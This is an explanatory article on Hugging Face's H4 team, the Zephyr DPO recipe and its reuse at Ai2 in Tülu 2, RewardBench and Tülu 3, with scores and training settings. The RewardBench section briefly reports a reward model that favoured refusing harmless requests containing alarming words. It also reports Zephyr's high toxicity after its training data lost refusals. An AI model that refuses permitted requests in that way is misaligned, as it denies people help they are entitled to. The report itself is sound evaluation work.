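# Nathan Lambert's and Nazneen Rajani's departures from Hugging Face's H4 team, and what became of its open alignment recipes

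## The H4 team and the two departures

H4 was a small team at Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public library of downloadable AI models. It formed in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to develop methods publicly for turning a language model that anyone can download into a helpful chatbot. The name is short for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy". H4 became known for Zephyr, a chat model from October 2023. Nathan Lambert, who had started the team, left that month for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Nazneen Rajani, who handled much of the team's data and evaluation work, left at around the same time to found the company Collinear AI.

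Very few people outside the large AI companies had done this kind of training in 2023, so it is fair to ask what know-how Lambert and Rajani took with them and how much of it was already public on Hugging Face's website.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage, and it writes a whole answer by adding one token after another, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The model learns this from huge quantities of text, in a long and expensive phase called pre-training. After pre-training alone, a model is not yet an assistant and may respond to a question by adding more questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards and turns the model into something people can use.

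OpenAI described the standard method in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Rajani explained it in *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, a lecture she gave to Stanford's CS25 class about a week after the Zephyr paper came out. The method starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write prompts and the answers they would want, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Lambert said he thought SFT could still do most of what people wanted, with very little computing power, in *RLHF 201*, an interview he gave to the Latent Space podcast soon after his move.

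Imitation requires someone to write a good answer, but judging answers is usually easier than writing them. Many people who couldn't write a decent poem can tell which of two poems they prefer. Preference data records such choices, with each entry containing a prompt, two answers, and a mark on the better one. Rajani showed her audience an example from H4's collection. Someone had asked the model for a text message wishing a husband a happy anniversary, then complained that the message left out the couple's eight years of marriage. The annotator chose between two revised versions and rated the gap between them 1 on a scale of 1 to 4, meaning the chosen version was only slightly better. Lambert argues in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such pairs have to stand in for a formula for what people like in an answer, because nobody can write one down.

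A reward model is a separate model that learns from many of these pairs to score any answer, giving higher scores to preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training nudges the chat model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point. Lambert told Latent Space that without this penalty, the model can pick up accidental features of the data, such as odd punctuation that the annotators happened to like, and that many practitioners find the training fails.

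Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in May 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly on a fixed set of answer pairs, making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. The chat model generates no new answers during training, which removes much of the engineering. DPO contains no reinforcement learning, but people in the field used "RLHF" loosely enough to include it, and Lambert described the first Zephyr model as trained with RLHF.

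### Why open groups were stuck

None of this was secret in early 2023, at least in outline. The trouble was everything that the outline left out.

Open groups could do the imitation step cheaply. Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models from that spring, learned from text that stronger proprietary models had written. But Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) observed in *Zephyr*, the paper on H4's model, that this work mostly stopped at SFT. Going further required preference data, and hardly any of it was open. Rajani recalled that when H4 began collecting data in January or February, very few datasets were available even for SFT, and most of those were machine-written. OpenAI had published a table of the task types in its InstructGPT data, but one category was labelled only "other". H4 couldn't know what it contained, so the team filled that category with computer code.

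Money helped less than one might expect. H4 sent model answers to several data vendors for a trial round of ratings, and Rajani, reading through the results, disagreed with most of them. She then had the team rate about 100 examples itself. The members barely agreed with one another either. Open models were so poor at the time that both answers were often bad, and choosing between them was close to tossing a coin. That seems to me the most telling detail in the whole account, because it means that

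 the shortage of good preference data was partly a shortage of models good enough to collect it from.

There was also no public test for reward models, so a group that trained one could not easily tell whether it was any good. H4 built an internal test from existing datasets. RLHF also needed staff, and before DPO caught on, Lambert's rule of thumb was that nobody should attempt it without a team of at least five.

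### What H4 did, and who did it

Lambert joined Hugging Face in May 2022 with a Berkeley doctorate and a background in reinforcement learning for robots. By his own account in *My path into AI*, he did little of consequence there until ChatGPT appeared. (The account is from Interconnects, the newsletter he founded and writes, which is the source of most of what is public about his move.) He then wrote an explanation of RLHF for the company's blog in about a week, though he had never implemented the method or read a full paper on it. No good introduction existed, and the post went viral. Hugging Face decided he should form a team around the post's success.

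As Rajani described it, the team planned to start with an open pre-trained model rather than pre-train its own, recreate OpenAI's alignment steps on top of it, and find out which data and settings worked. H4 would then publish the result as a recipe.

Rajani came from Salesforce, where she had led a research team on language generation. At H4 she worked on which data to buy and how to measure it. The team bought 10,000 written demonstrations for SFT and 20,000 rated dialogues for preference training, for about half a million dollars. Each week, annotators chatted with H4's current model and rated its answers, and the team retrained the model on those ratings before the next round. Zephyr, the model that made H4 well known, was trained on pairs from public datasets rated by GPT-4 and used none of the human data the team had bought.

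Lambert's list of the team's achievements is longer and more rueful. They modernised TRL, Hugging Face's software library for this kind of training, "fumbled through some human data contracts", replicated datasets, built a leaderboard and trained some models. He also wrote that the other engineers were "definitely out-contributing" him, and that his niche turned out to be explaining open science to others.

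Lewis Tunstall and Edward Beeching seem to have been the people closest to the training itself, though the evidence comes mostly from author lists. They are listed as equal first contributors in the Zephyr paper, and its references name both among the makers of TRL and of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models hosted under H4's account.

### Lambert's move to Ai2

Lambert's posts on Interconnects show that he moved from Hugging Face to Ai2 in October 2023. On 11 October, in *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)*, he wrote that he had finished at Hugging Face that week. Two weeks later, in *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, he wrote that he would start his new job "next week". *Why I build open language models* gives 30 October 2024 as his first anniversary at Ai2, so he started on 30 October 2023. In *Farewell Ai2*, his leaving post of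 2026, he also remembered starting in October. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), a paper from November 2023, already lists Ai2 as his employer.

Lambert explained his departure more bluntly in later posts than he did when he left. In 2025 he blamed a nine-hour time difference with his colleagues and some minor cultural differences. He also said the team was "too small" and that Hugging Face could have made it much more effective by adding engineers and the right managers. In 2026 he said he left because of burnout from remote work. Hindsight may have made these accounts a little harsher, since the post he wrote on leaving calls his time there "a great partnership" and praises the independence he had. But he showed signs of the same discontent in 2023. Discussing another possible employer, he remarked that it was hard to join a team that was not central to a company's product,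 "given my experiences at HuggingFace". He also did not much want to build another RLHF pipeline straight away, having spent eight months setting one up.

Lambert was drawn to Ai2 after a chance meeting with Luca Soldaini, who worked there and told him it was hiring. They met in Hawaii in the summer of 2023, when Lambert was giving a tutorial on RLHF at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. He wanted to keep learning about RLHF and writing in public, and he saw a chance to "level up" his open post-training work. He also received an offer from Databricks and verbal offers from Scale AI and Contextual AI, while Meta's Llama team turned him down after an on-site interview. He had the impression that Ai2 had come late to RLHF and wanted someone to help it understand the method. He formed that view as a candidate, from a few conversations, so it is better evidence of why Ai2 hired him than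 of what its researchers could already do.

### Rajani's move, and the team of two

The exact date of Rajani's departure and her reason for leaving are not public. Welcome to the Jungle's *Collinear AI*, a company profile on a jobs site, gives 2023 as the year her company was founded, while Populer's *About Collinear AI*, a less detailed directory entry, gives 2024. Hugging Face's *Nazneen Rajani* profile page lists her as a member of both H4 and Collinear AI, without dates.

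The Stanford lecture is the best clue, but it is ambiguous. Rajani opened by saying "I was part of this team called the H4", which sounds as if she had left. But her host introduced her as being from Hugging Face, she said "we" would release Zephyr's code and data that week, and she closed by saying she was grateful to be part of the team. She may have been leaving, or she may just have been using the past tense for a year's finished work.

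On 8 November 2023 TechCrunch described H4 as a team of two, Tunstall and Beeching. If that was right, Rajani had left the team by then, probably within days of the lecture, although she could have stayed at Hugging Face in another role for a while.

The same report seems inconsistent with the Zephyr paper, which had come out only weeks earlier and listed 14 authors, all under the H4 team's name. Most likely, the paper credits everyone whose work went into the model, while TechCrunch counted the people still working on the team. Eleven of the 14 had helped to make TRL or the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Zephyr relied on TRL for its training and on the leaderboard for part of its testing. One of the 14 was Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and so hardly an ordinary member of a small team.

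Lambert and Rajani are third and fourth on the author list, after Tunstall and Beeching, the two people in TechCrunch's report. Lambert has written that the final version, Zephyr Beta, "was actually trained after I left, but on infrastructure I helped build". The timing is tight but quite possible, since a training run took only two to four hours.

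## What Tülu 2 took from the Zephyr recipe

Ai2 released Tülu 2, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, in November 2023, within weeks of the Zephyr paper and of Lambert's arrival. Its makers were open about where the last stage of training came from. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, write that they followed the Zephyr approach to DPO, down to the settings. So H4's recipe certainly reached Ai2. It is much less certain that Lambert had to be there for that to happen. (Both models are museum pieces by now, and every score below is a 2023 score.)

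### How H4 made Zephyr

H4 started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that Tunstall and colleagues considered the best of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on all of it produced a model that capitalised words oddly and often opened replies with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team fixed the capitalisation, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out the unhelpful replies, leaving about 200,000 conversations.

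The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 rated every answer on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. H4 turned these ratings into pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and drawing the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and the task easier.

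*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, showed that the UltraFeedback pairs favour helpfulness over safety. It compared the dataset's labels with the preferences of three reward models on 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose models matched the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a model trained on safety data matched them 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. H4 had warned in 2023 that it was aiming for helpfulness and had not dealt with safety.

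### The DPO loss

The last step was DPO. For every pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

- x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer (w for "winner") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "loser").
- π is the model in training. π(y_w|x) is the probability that it would write the whole preferred answer in response to the prompt.
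- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT.
- log is the natural logarithm. Each log-ratio is positive if the answer has become more likely since SFT and negative if it has become less likely.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

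The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between the answers' rewards. "Direct Preference Optimization" showed that the reward can be written in terms of the chat model itself, as β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share a prompt, so that term cancels and only the two log-ratios remain.

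At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so both log-ratios for a preference pair are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training then moves the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3, the preferred answer has become about 7 times more likely and the rejected one about 20 times less likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β = 0.1, the value H4 used, gives a margin of 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.622, so the loss has fallen to about 0.474.

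The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although the preferred answer would then be less likely than before training. Lambert mentions this kind of oddity in *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 Interconnects post, and reassures readers that falling rewards are normal in DPO. With β = 0.01, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 would give a margin of 0.05 and a loss of 0.668, so the model would have to move much further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount. β therefore controls how far the model moves from the reference, as the penalty does in ordinary RLHF.

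H4 trained on the pairs three times (three epochs), in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 5e-7. The learning rate controls how much the model's weights change at each update, and H4's was 600 times smaller than the 3e-4 that many practitioners used by default. It may have been the most important number in the recipe. DPO had been public since May, but no model trained with it had attracted notice. In his 2024 Stanford talk *Aligning Open Language Models*, Lambert recalled that he and others had been "kind of losing hope" in DPO, and he listed very low learning rates among the things that got it to work.

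The evidence for three epochs of DPO is weaker. After the first epoch, the model already separated preferred from rejected answers in its training data almost perfectly, which normally means it is memorising. Its chat scores didn't drop, however, and the version with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO scored best. Lambert thought the differences between these versions were probably noise.

### What the scores meant

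H4 relied mainly on two tests of chat ability. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in areas such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. AlpacaEval has 805 single prompts. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

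Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86 and 92.66%, and GPT-4 scored 8.99 and 95.28%. Zephyr's results were striking for a model that a small team could train in an afternoon, though it was far behind the proprietary models in maths and coding.

Tunstall and colleagues tested the steps separately to see how much of Zephyr's performance came from DPO. With SFT alone, Mistral 7B scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and 85.65% on AlpacaEval. Adding one epoch of DPO raised the scores to 7.00 and 86.07%. They call this a large increase on both tests, but the AlpacaEval gain of 0.4 points is well inside the margin of error. The higher AlpacaEval score came only with the final model, which had three epochs of DPO. DPO without SFT scored just 4.76 and 30.76%, because the model never properly learned the chat format and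 kept printing the markers that separate one speaker from the next. More SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers didn't help, which suggests that the model learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from good examples alone.

A more awkward problem is that GPT-4 rated the training pairs and then scored both tests. A model trained on GPT-4's ratings should do well when GPT-4 is the judge, whether or not people like the model's answers. H4 acknowledged that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and towards models trained on its output. Lambert went a bit further in Interconnects and suggested that the overlap could count as a hard-to-measure form of contamination.

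The choice of judge also affected the scores. When Ai2 retested Zephyr with one fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr's AlpacaEval score was 86.3% instead of 90.60%, though its MT-Bench score hardly changed. A four-point AlpacaEval gap between two papers therefore means very little.

Argilla, a data company, used the Zephyr recipe to train its own model, Notus, and found that some UltraFeedback answers had a perfect 10 alongside a scathing written critique. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 faulty examples. Argilla then rebuilt the pairs using GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities instead of its overall score, which changed the preferred answer in about half of them. Notus scored 7.30 and 91.42%, almost the same as Zephyr. Either the recipe works despite a great deal of disagreement about which answer is better, or the tests are not sensitive enough to detect the effect.

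### From 7 billion parameters to 70 billion

Tunstall and colleagues at H4 wrote that they didn't know whether their method would work on much larger models such as Llama 2 70B, and Ai2 later tested it at that scale.

| | Zephyr-7B-β | Tülu 2 with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) |
| SFT data | about 200,000 UltraChat conversations | Tülu 2 mix, 326,154 examples |
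| SFT epochs | 1 | 2 |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback pairs | UltraFeedback pairs |
| DPO learning rate | 5e-7 | 5e-7 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DPO batch size | 32 | 32 |
| DPO epochs | 3 | 3 |
| Training code | TRL | EasyLM, written in JAX |
| Hardware | 16 Nvidia A100 chips | Google TPU v3 chips |

The DPO rows match, but nearly everything else differs. Ai2 used JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, so it needed a separate implementation of DPO. The Tülu 2 mix combines human-written and machine-written examples from 11 sources, none of which is UltraChat. The examples include reasoning problems, code, scientific papers and conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

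At 7B, Tülu 2 with DPO scored 6.27 on MT-Bench, against 7.35 for Zephyr in the same paper, so the DPO settings alone were not enough to match Zephyr. Lambert attributed some of the gap to Mistral being the better base model at small sizes. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text, a classifier judged 64% of Zephyr's responses toxic, compared with 0.5% for the 7B Tülu 2 model. Lambert blamed Zephyr's high rate on H4's filtering of UltraChat, which had removed refusals along with irritating disclaimers.

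Lambert told Latent Space that for the 70B run, the team copied all the settings, ran no ablations (tests that change one ingredient at a time) and got a good model on the first try. He wrote elsewhere that this had never happened to him before. Ivison (2023) also says the recipe "worked straightaway" in *Camels in a changing climate*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. Training took about seven days.

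By Lambert's account, the AlpacaEval score rose by 5 points in the first epoch, another 4 in the second, and only marginally in the third, which the team kept "for mostly vibes reasons". (His rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total in the paper.) The final scores from Ivison and colleagues are less uniformly good than the story suggests:

| Tülu 2 70B | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
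| AlpacaEval | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 53.6 | 35.8 |
| Average of seven tests, including AlpacaEval and TyDiQA | 73.8 | 72.1 |

DPO made the model a better chatbot, as judged by GPT-4, but much worse in languages other than English and slightly worse on average. Ai2 attributed the drop in TyDiQA to its SFT and preference data both being mostly English, so that DPO pushed the model further from other languages. That is plausible, but nobody tested it for the paper.

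Ai2 also found that UltraFeedback contained questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so it left TruthfulQA out of its comparisons. H4 had used the same test to check that training hadn't made Zephyr less truthful. Because of the overlap, Zephyr's score of 57.44, the best among the 7B models H4 compared, can't be trusted.

Human users provided better evidence. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added the 70B model to the site, where people compare answers to their own prompts. Ivison reported that it matched a version of GPT-3.5 and beat every other open model tested. These human comparisons partly address the worry that GPT-4 was grading its own work. But he gave no Arena rating for the model before DPO, so the result doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

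A single 70B run couldn't show which parts of the recipe mattered. Lambert suspected that UltraFeedback had helped, along with the learning rate. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) presented preliminary results to Stanford students the following May that gave this some support. DPO with UltraFeedback improved the scores of the 13B version of Tülu 2 more than DPO with an older set of human preferences from Anthropic.

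H4 later revised the settings that Ai2 had copied. It learned of the faulty UltraFeedback labels and discovered a bug in TRL that had ended SFT early. After allowing for both, H4 found that one epoch with β = 0.01 worked about as well as three with β = 0.1, according to *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*. Ai2 had probably spent several days of computing on unnecessary epochs.

### Was it Lambert's doing?

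Ai2 already had most of what Tülu 2 needed before Lambert joined. It might look as if he brought the recipe with him, because he had co-authored the Zephyr paper and a model with Zephyr's settings came out the month after he arrived.

The first Tülu models date from June 2023. The paper on them, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), lists Yizhong Wang first and Hamish Ivison second. The Tülu 2 paper reverses their order and gives email addresses only for them. Lambert is fourth of its 11 authors, but the paper marks all 11 as equal contributors, so the order is only weak evidence of who did what. The data is stronger evidence of continuity with Tülu 1. Before a final round of filtering, about four fifths of the examples in the Tülu 2 mix came from datasets that Ai2 had already used for Tülu 1. The team also reused most of its earlier tests.

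The DPO code was Ivison's. Lambert told Latent Space that Ivison already had it when Lambert "showed up", and that Ai2 had access to Google's chips for research. In his 2024 talk, Lambert said that his colleagues "were already working on this project" and that he had helped finish it. In Interconnects in 2026, he described his role as coaching Ai2 on how to release models well, and said he often gets more credit than he deserves for the institute's success. Lambert plays down his own part in all three accounts, which makes them worth taking seriously, since people tend to remember their own contributions generously.

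Ai2 didn't need Lambert for the settings either, because the Zephyr paper had listed the learning rate, β, batch size and number of epochs in October. On 10 November H4 released the training code in the first version of Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, a public collection of scripts and recipes in which one file lists every setting for a training run. The same release included No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 human-written examples, probably the demonstrations that H4 had paid for earlier in the year.

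The Handbook lists Lambert and Rajani as its third and fourth authors, but in a later count of 103 code changes, Tunstall had made 50, Lambert 3 and Rajani none. Such counts don't measure planning or data collection, where Rajani did much of her work, but they suggest that the people who knew the code best were still at Hugging Face.

Ai2 also had other people to ask. Both papers thank Eric Mitchell and Rafael Rafailov, two of the inventors of DPO, for discussing the method. Argilla got the published recipe to work "out-of-the-box" for Notus, although it too had talked to H4. It was also training a model the same size as Zephyr from H4's own SFT checkpoint, a much easier test than training a 70B model in different code.

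Lambert does seem to have pushed Ai2 to go ahead. He told Latent Space that people there were discussing the idea and he said they should "just train it and release it", because nobody had yet used DPO at that scale. Having worked on Zephyr, he had better reason than most to think that a week on a large cluster would not be wasted. Ai2 might well have tried it without him, since Ivison had the code and Zephyr's success was public, but it could easily have done so later or with a smaller model.

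## RewardBench, Tülu 3 and Olmo: Ai2's post-training after Tülu 2

RewardBench, a public test for reward models, is easier to trace to Lambert than Tülu 2 is. He is its first author, and Ai2 released it in March 2024, five months after he arrived. While he was at H4, the team had no such public test and had to build its own internal one. Lambert therefore probably brought the idea with him, or at least the frustration behind it, though the benchmark itself was Ai2's work.

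### How RewardBench works

Researchers had mostly tested reward models on held-out examples from older preference datasets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that accuracy on those sets tops out at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed. Newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test set. The RewardBench team therefore looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason a person can check, such as a bug or a factual error in the other answer.

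Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and passes if the chosen one gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. There are 2,985 items in four categories:

| Category | Items | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Tell a good chat answer from a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Handle trick questions and answers that read well but miss the point |
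| Safety | 740 | Favour refusals of dangerous requests, and real answers to harmless requests that only sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Tell correct maths and code from versions with mistakes |

A fifth part, about 17,200 items from the older preference sets, has half the weight of each of the others in the final score.

This test also works for a model trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Each answer's score is the scaled log-ratio from the DPO loss, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Scaling by β doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the model passes whenever the chosen answer has the higher log-ratio.

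A DPO model's RewardBench score measures how training shifted its preferences, not how well it answers. Suppose DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen answer from −42 to −40 and that of the rejected answer from −31 to −30. The model passes because the chosen answer's log-ratio (+2) is higher than the rejected answer's (+1), but it is still about 22,000 times (e^10) more likely to write the rejected answer.

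Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models. The best, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scored 89.0. Tülu 2 70B scored 76.1, the first version of Zephyr 73.4, Zephyr Beta 71.8 and Tülu 2 7B 71.7. Tülu 2 70B had a small advantage, since 95 of the chat items pair its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

Some models behaved oddly on particular subsets in ways their averages didn't show. Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4 overall but only 31.3%, far worse than guessing, on a set of Chat Hard items where the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. On safety, UltraRM-13B favoured the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did so for 93% of them, but it also favoured refusing most of the harmless requests that contained alarming words. Zephyr Beta scored 61.0 on safety, down from 74.3 for the first version, a drop the RewardBench team also blamed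 on the missing refusals.

### What a RewardBench score predicts

A good RewardBench score is only useful if the reward model helps to train a better chat model. Lambert and his colleagues admitted that they had not yet shown this. In October 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Evan Frick and colleagues, reported that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

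Ai2 replaced RewardBench with *RewardBench 2* in June 2025 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The team, which again included Lambert, wanted prompts that developers had not already seen. The first version had reused prompts from popular chat tests, so a reward model could look good at predicting results on those tests partly because it had already been exposed to the questions. About 70% of the new prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots.

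RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Outside the ties category, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. The ties category has prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring red over green.

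Scores fell by about 20 points on average. Part of the drop comes from the format, since random guessing now scores 25%. A reward model that rates the right answer above each of the three wrong ones 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would rate it above all three only 73% of the time. Some of the new material was also hard in itself. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1 but scored 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

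Malik and colleagues then checked the scores against two practical uses. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a chat model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the results was 0.87.

RewardBench 2 scores were a weaker guide to results in RLHF. Malik and colleagues used PPO, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train chat models with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model family from the chat model being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using a high scorer's recipe, rather than download that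 model. This is a fairly serious limit for a leaderboard, since its obvious use is choosing which model to download.

Researchers were still using both versions of RewardBench in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, used RewardBench 2, without the ties, to test ways of guiding AI judges.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

In the summer of 2024 Lambert started recruiting colleagues for what he called a "big frontier post-training project". He recalled on Interconnects that the goal was to post-train Meta's Llama base models better than Meta had. He sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 and won an internal award as "The Cat Herder".

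The result was Tülu 3, released that November. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes Zephyr and Tülu 2 as outdated on many measures only a year after they came out, and notes that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data.

The team began by gathering about 23 million prompts, mostly from public datasets, and removed those that overlapped with its tests. It dropped ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users that had been used in Tülu 2, because those users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training. To fill gaps in maths, coding and instruction following, the team had GPT-4o write new prompts from the point of view of many invented people, to make the prompts more varied.

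For SFT the team used 939,344 prompts, nearly three times as many as for Tülu 2. These included 100,000 multilingual prompts, a sensible addition because DPO had badly hurt Tülu 2's performance in other languages. The main test suite had no multilingual test, so its results don't show whether they helped.

The team next ran DPO on 354,192 preference examples. Zephyr and Tülu 2 had learned entirely from answers that other models wrote. For Tülu 3, the team also generated answers with its own SFT model and compared them with other models' answers to the same prompts. Such pairs can include the model's own mistakes. The team also changed the DPO loss to account for the length of each answer.

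The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the chat model's answers instead of a learned reward model scoring them. On a maths problem, the model gets a fixed reward for the correct answer and nothing otherwise. If the prompt asks for exactly three paragraphs, the program can count them. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. This avoids the errors of a reward model, but it only works for tasks with answers that a program can check.

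The average scores show how much each stage contributed:

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

(The 405B model came later, and its average covers a slightly different set of tests.)

RLVR added the least, though it is the part people remember. At 8B it raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, but at 70B it did not improve the overall average. The largest gain on a single maths test was at 405B, where the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 59.9 to 67.3.

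Tülu 3 beat Llama 3.1 Instruct on average at all three sizes, but at 70B the lead came entirely from two of the 12 tests. It scored 49.8 to Llama's 33.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the chat test, and 88.3 to 76.5 on safety. On the other ten, Llama averaged 78.0 and Tülu 3 averaged 77.7. Matching Meta with data and code that anyone could inspect was still a big step up from Tülu 2. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 66.5, ahead of Tülu 3 8B, so the abstract's claim that Tülu 3 also surpassed Qwen 2.5 does not hold at every size.

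### What came from H4

H4's clearest contribution to Tülu 3 is No Robots, a human-written dataset that H4 published in November 2023. The Tülu 3 team used 9,500 of its prompts in SFT, about 1% of the SFT prompts, and the same number in DPO. Lambert and colleagues credit the dataset to Rajani, who never joined Ai2, and her co-authors.

A larger contribution, 64,312 of the SFT prompts, came from NuminaMath-TIR, a 2024 maths dataset whose first author, Edward Beeching, had stayed at Hugging Face. Both datasets were public, so Ai2 could use them regardless of whom it employed. H4 also influenced the choice of UltraFeedback, which was not its own data. The Tülu 3 team justified including it partly by citing Zephyr's results.

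Shengyi Huang, who co-wrote the Zephyr paper with Lambert, had also moved from Hugging Face to Ai2 by November 2024. He is fourth on the Tülu 3 author list, marked as a core contributor, and in 2025 he co-wrote an Ai2 paper on teaching models to follow instructions that a program can check. The Tülu 3 team therefore included at least two people who had worked on Zephyr, alongside Hamish Ivison and others from the earlier Tülu teams.

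RLVR did not come from H4's published recipe, which had no reinforcement learning stage. The recipe also didn't include collecting new preference pairs from the model's own answers, or using a second set of tests that the team did not look at during development. The team called RLVR a novel method but also described it as an adaptation of standard reinforcement learning, with a program in place of the reward model, so how new it was depends partly on the definition. Ai2 coined the name, which has remained in use.

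### Olmo and the late turn to reasoning

Tülu 3 still depended on Meta's base models, whose training data was private. Ai2's Olmo models are fully open, including their pre-training data. Lambert played a modest part in the first one, in early 2024, writing that he "squeaked onto the papers" by being helpful and doing some basic post-training. OLMo 2 was much more closely connected to the Tülu work. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) adopted the best practices from Tülu 3, favoured data with permissive licences and extended the RLVR stage.

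By then the field was moving towards reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. OpenAI had introduced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Programs that check answers are well suited to training such models because they can reward a correct result however many steps it takes. Ai2 had published a version of this idea in November 2024, so it looked well placed for this shift.

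Olmo 3 came out another year later, on 20 November 2025, when Lambert announced it on Interconnects. Ai2 had hoped to release it in June or July. He later wrote that "we were too slow to react to reasoning models", given how similar the Tülu 3 work had been. He also said the delay gave Ai2 a chance to train a larger model.

The main model, Olmo 3 Think, extended Ai2's post-training to these intermediate steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents the 32-billion-parameter version as the strongest fully open reasoning model of its time. It came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba had released Qwen's weights without the data, whereas researchers using Olmo 3 could trace a chain of reasoning back to training examples.

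### 2026: Lambert leaves Ai2

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive since July 2023, stepped down in early 2026, and Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. Hilf said that such work was "really hard" to do inside a nonprofit, and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donated money. He said Ai2 would continue with Olmo and had funding in place for all its 2026 programmes.

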